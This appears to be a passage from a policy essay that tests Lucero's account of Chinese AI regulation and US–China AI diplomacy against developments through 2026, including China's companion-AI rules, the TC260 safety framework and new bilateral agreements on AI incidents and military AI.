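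The 2026 rules on human-like AI services move further from Lucero's description. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 still bans content that incites subversion, violates socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. But it also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into harmful decisions, behaviour that makes users dependent on the service, and content that encourages suicide.

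Many of the duties that follow are concrete. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent before offering children under 14 any other human-like service. They must send users who show signs of dependence a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. If someone appears suicidal, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also complete a safety assessment before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Size can therefore trigger an assessment even if the service has no influence on public opinion.

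These rules also softened between draft and final text. The December 2025 draft could have covered nearly every chatbot, since most can simulate a personality and respond to emotion. Hong Yanqing, the scholar who helped draft the 2018 personal information standard, proposed classing a conversation as "emotional interaction" if the system met two of three conditions: it actively recognised emotions, the results affected its answers, and it used a structured empathetic style. The final rules took a simpler approach, excluding customer service, general question answering, work assistants, education and research. The draft also required each user's consent before a company trained a model on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan had identified this requirement as a prime candidate for softening, and the final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

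Singer and Sheehan consider the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond its early focus on content. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, see the same shift towards AI's effects on psychology, behaviour and social relationships. They also point to new ethics review measures from ten government departments, which turn abstract principles into procedures officials can check. Lucero had qualified his summary with "so far", and by 2026 it no longer described the newest rules.

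His view of who holds authority has held up better. In China, the CAC is the main enforcer, and lawsuits and precedent play little role, whereas California's law on companion chatbots lets users sue for damages. However skilled the judges of China's internet courts are, they will probably have little influence on how these rules are interpreted.

### Safety and frontier risk

"Frontier risk" means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. American officials raised several AI dangers at talks in Geneva in May 2024. Lucero reported that many Chinese experts found such risks "rather abstract or distant" compared with US export controls, which were already hurting China's AI industry. Many also saw the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as a way to lock China into second place. He wrote that both governments worried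 about AI in military decisions, but that China's government did not necessarily see this as more urgent than its political goals, or even as separate from them.

On 9 September 2024, a month after the essay, the standards group TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal China had announced the year before, and to build consensus on preventing AI safety risks. This supports Lucero's point that safety and politics go together. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" of risks, principles and countermeasures, meant to prepare for more detailed rules.

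SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version came out on 15 September 2025 with a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment found that this version discussed catastrophic risks in more depth. The framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because the broad datasets used to train models may include the basics. Carnegie called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training AI inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

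The framework's addendum on trustworthy AI requires ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, quoted by the state newspaper China Daily, said its purpose was to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. This makes it hard to argue that Chinese authorities treat frontier risk as merely an American talking point. But the framework also covers the risk that AI could disrupt the "traditional social order" and weaken people's capacity for independent learning. In 2024, American officials wanted to discuss a short list of security threats separately from other issues, whereas the framework groups such threats with social stability.

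The other new development was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the time of an AI summit in Paris. Carnegie describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes that research and test advanced models in Britain, the United States and other countries. China was left out of the international network of those institutes when the network began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to join international discussions. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged the association to be "potentially a kernel of important things to come", and other Chinese work on catastrophic risk to be at a very early stage. The launch is better evidence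 that China wants a part in international discussions of frontier risk than that it has begun to control that risk at home.

The Interim Measures leave a large gap because they do not apply to a model until a company offers it to the public. A laboratory could train and use a dangerous system internally without any duty under them. The framework discusses such dangers but is not law.

It may still lead to law. The 2025 framework listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk, a draft regulation followed that December, and binding rules were in force by July 2026. For frontier risk, the process has got as far as plans for technical standards, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in early 2025.

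## What US–China talks on AI can achieve

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Lucero spent most of an essay that August explaining why. He concluded that politics and institutions would continue to constrain official talks, and that experts outside government could achieve much more. The two governments have since reached several official agreements on AI, all narrow and short on detail. Lucero had recommended narrow agreements, but he had expected less from official talks.

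### Why Geneva produced so little

US officials called the talks "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials used similar words. The US side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American export controls on AI chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table", with no cooperation project or new rules.

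Lucero begins with what each government can do at home. American regulators deal with AI sector by sector, as the Food and Drug Administration does for AI-assisted medical products. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed federal agencies but did not regulate private use. Lucero doubted that Congress could pass a general AI law, and expected a court challenge if it did, because the Supreme Court seemed inclined to treat code as protected speech. (One of the two cases he cites, *Murthy v. Missouri*, is weak support because the Court did not decide the speech question.) National security is the exception, where the government has broad authority.

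The American delegation wanted to discuss specific dangers that its government could act on, such as autonomous weapons, AI-assisted biological warfare, and advanced systems in the hands of non-state groups. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the delegation, and both specialised more in emerging technology than in China.

The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The CAC and the science and industry ministries attended in support. Lucero thinks Chinese leaders saw the talks as about US–China relations first and AI second, and considered the subject too important to leave to technical experts or company heads. They would not discuss AI risks separately from export controls. He also thinks both governments wanted other countries to see them talking, which is a reason to meet even when nobody expects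 an agreement.

Ryan Hass, a former US official who helps run an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts, has a simpler explanation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Better preparation could fix the problem if Hass is right, but the mismatch should recur if, as Lucero argues, each government's institutions produce it. Both could be partly right, since diplomats can agree on an agenda in advance even when their governments want different ones.

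### Narrow agreements and unofficial talks

Lucero thought AI was too broad a subject, and the two governments' aims too far apart, for a single treaty. He proposed separate agreements on particular uses of AI, such as one ensuring that humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He also wanted more government agencies to join the official talks, so that regulators could meet their counterparts.

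Lucero expected unofficial "track two" talks to do most of the hard work on specific problems. Participants could prepare for official agreements and work out how to implement them. For an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, each government would need to understand how the other's military would apply it, which they could not learn from a statement of principles.

Lucero's own account of China gives reason to doubt how much these talks can achieve. The Party's discourse power may leave Chinese participants little freedom to offer new positions or take unwelcome conclusions home. Lucero partly answers this by noting that track two talks often start in private. Privacy may be enough for technical questions, such as how to test a model, but it helps less with questions about how the Chinese military would use a weapon. Academics may not know the answers and could not reveal them if they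 did.

### Nuclear weapons, the hotline and fentanyl

Lucero compares AI with nuclear weapons mainly to show how they differ. A president can control the launch of nuclear weapons but will not approve every use of a drone, and many more agencies and companies have AI. The comparison supports his point about implementation, perhaps more than he realised, because even an agreement on nuclear weapons needs the detailed work he associates with drones. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. A human might make the final decision and still rely on an AI system's warning of an attack.

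His second comparison is with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lucero thought American and Chinese leaders had ample reason to set one up too, given the use of AI in warfare and the tensions over Taiwan and the South China Sea. This is a good argument for crisis communication, but the hotline is no evidence for unofficial talks because it connected two governments.

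Lucero's only example of track two (unofficial) talks producing results is fentanyl. Biden raised the drug with Xi in 2023, and the two reached a political agreement. Unofficial dialogues, law-enforcement cooperation and intelligence sharing followed, and China cracked down on fentanyl factories. But the leaders' agreement came first, police and intelligence work is official, and Lucero does not separate out what the unofficial talks contributed. The example better supports his recommendation to combine official and unofficial talks than his claim that unofficial channels can do much more. Fentanyl is also an easier subject than AI, because a government can check whether a factory has closed much more easily than it can find out what a laboratory is doing with an AI model.

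### Capability governance and subject governance

Lucero divided AI governance into two questions, which the abstract of Xiao's 2025 interview for Fudan University calls "capability governance" and "subject governance". Capability governance is about who can develop AI, and the main obstacles are the trade and political barriers that leading powers are raising. Subject governance is about what companies, countries and private actors do with AI, and "subject" seems to mean those actors. The difficulty there is to identify problems that countries share, and then find mechanisms that work across different institutions. The terms are probably the editors', since Lucero does not use them in the interview.

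The distinction fits the Geneva talks well, although he did not apply it to them. American officials wanted to discuss how people use AI, while Chinese officials also wanted to discuss who may buy AI chips.

Lucero told Xiao that the incentives for major countries to work together were not yet strong enough to produce action. The United States and China might come to see dialogue as in their interest, even as a way to compete, "but we are not there yet". He thought the main difficulty was how countries communicate about risks, more than the risks themselves or the technology. Acting on shared concerns in a coordinated and credible way was much harder than listing them. He also suggested that the two countries could set up a framework to help others develop AI, though he considered this unlikely.

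### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, three months after the essay, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is almost exactly what Lucero had given as an example. Geopolitechs calls this the first such confirmation by the two countries' leaders. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing it but doesn't explain how. If so, the talks achieved more than they seemed to at the time. In the Fudan interview, Lucero used the Lima statement as an example of an agreement that quickly becomes complicated in practice.

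The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. After Trump returned to office, their negotiations on AI were mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and mentioned the jump in capability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump was less committed, saying he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while competing. Both governments had therefore decided that talks were worthwhile even as they competed, a point Lucero had said they had not reached.

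In September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the governments had agreed on a communication channel for such incidents, but not on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

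Some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and Lucero had suggested something similar. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, warned in May that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel may be most useful for preventing that mistake, but only if each government is willing to admit to a malfunction.

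Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

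The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Lucero had warned about this gap between principle and practice in his discussion of autonomous weapons.

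### Export controls

Lucero expected American export controls to remain, and they have. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the improved relationship. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders left the chip dispute unresolved.

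However, the chip controls did not prevent agreement. Stanciuc reported that the September talks on incident alerts left chip controls out, though Chinese officials had refused to separate the two subjects in 2024. In 2026 they accepted a dialogue and an incident channel even though the chip restrictions had not been lifted, which is more than Lucero's essay would suggest.

Chinese officials may still have linked AI to other parts of the relationship. China did not get chips that week, but the same round of negotiations produced other things it wanted, including tariff cuts on about US$30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade truce. This fits Lucero's view that the state of US–China relations determines which AI agreements are possible, and it suggests that the AI agreements may not survive a trade dispute.

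### Who leads the new dialogue

Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China and Bessent for the United States. In *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) placed the dialogue within the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism, which the two men also head. They held the first session during the trade talks of 20–23 September and agreed to hold another by the end of November.

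This largely confirms Lucero's account of the Chinese side. The foreign ministry is no longer in charge, but the leadership still treats AI as one part of the wider relationship with the US and has put a senior political figure at the top. Quartz (2026) had reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send. Specialists may still do much of the work under He. Geopolitechs, replying to a reader after the Geneva talks, said Chinese agencies were still competing to lead AI governance and expected one of them to end up coordinating the others without leading them.

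The American delegation changed more than the Chinese one. Technology officials led it in 2024, but two years later its leader was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also negotiates tariffs. The constitution and the sector-by-sector approach of American regulators had not changed, so they can't explain the new leadership. The president's preferences explain it better. Domestic law probably matters more for what the delegation can promise than for who leads it. Bessent said in May that everything AI companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary, so he could not easily commit them to a test or a delay.

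As a result, the mismatch of 2024 has mostly disappeared. Economic negotiators now lead both delegations, and they know each other and have a trade deal to protect. They should find it easier to agree on an agenda, but they may know less about AI than Chhabra and Center did.

### Whether official talks have better prospects now

On the eve of the Beijing summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued for official talks in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). His account of Geneva is nearly the same as Lucero's: the Americans brought technical experts, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer argues that Chinese views of the danger have changed since. For instance, Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.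 Leading models have also found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same.

Singer's agenda is as narrow as Lucero's. The governments would start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. The disagreement with Lucero is therefore about whether governments can now do this work themselves. The 2026 agreements support Singer's view that governments are willing to try. They are weaker evidence that the talks will achieve anything substantive, because exchanging views on testing requires much less than accepting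 each other's test results.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that some former American officials think the talks are useful even without agreements, because they give the US government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably learn from the talks too.

Others think such meetings are mostly for show. One comment on Geopolitechs called the Geneva talks "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", since the two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. Lucero wrote that both countries would keep giving "lip service" to dialogue. The criticism is fair of the Geneva meeting itself, but less fair if the meeting helped bring about the Lima statement. The 2026 dialogue will be easier to judge once the governments have defined an "incident" and one government has reported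 one.

### Evidence on track two

Many unofficial talks are under way. NPR found think tanks and universities in both countries discussing the shared dangers of AI before the September summit. One of the longest-running talks, a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, is seven years old.

Two American participants in the dialogue, Hass and R. David Edelman, defend it in Brookings' podcast. Edelman mainly argues that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for ideas. Governments can also disown whatever the participants suggest. Hass has heard scepticism about such talks in government and since leaving it, and admits that some meetings seem to make no progress before a sudden step forward. Both are former officials who know what governments need from outside experts, but neither names a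 policy that came out of their dialogue.

The AI incident channel is the most promising candidate for an idea that governments took from unofficial talks. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, publicly called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So did Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre that interviewed Lucero. The governments agreed to such a channel four months later. They may have taken the idea from these experts, but Lucero had already suggested a hotline in 2024, and anyone familiar with the Cold War could have thought of it. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that officials took from an unofficial meeting, or an official's account of using such a draft.

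Lucero writes that the main conclusions of track two talks "usually inform policymaking processes in both countries", but his only example is fentanyl. He organises such talks, Singer convenes them, and Hass and Edelman have spent seven years on theirs, so all four have a professional interest in the claim. Lucero also claims, more modestly, that unofficial talks can give each side a better understanding of the other's institutions. This is easier to accept, because it can be true even if no government takes the participants' advice.
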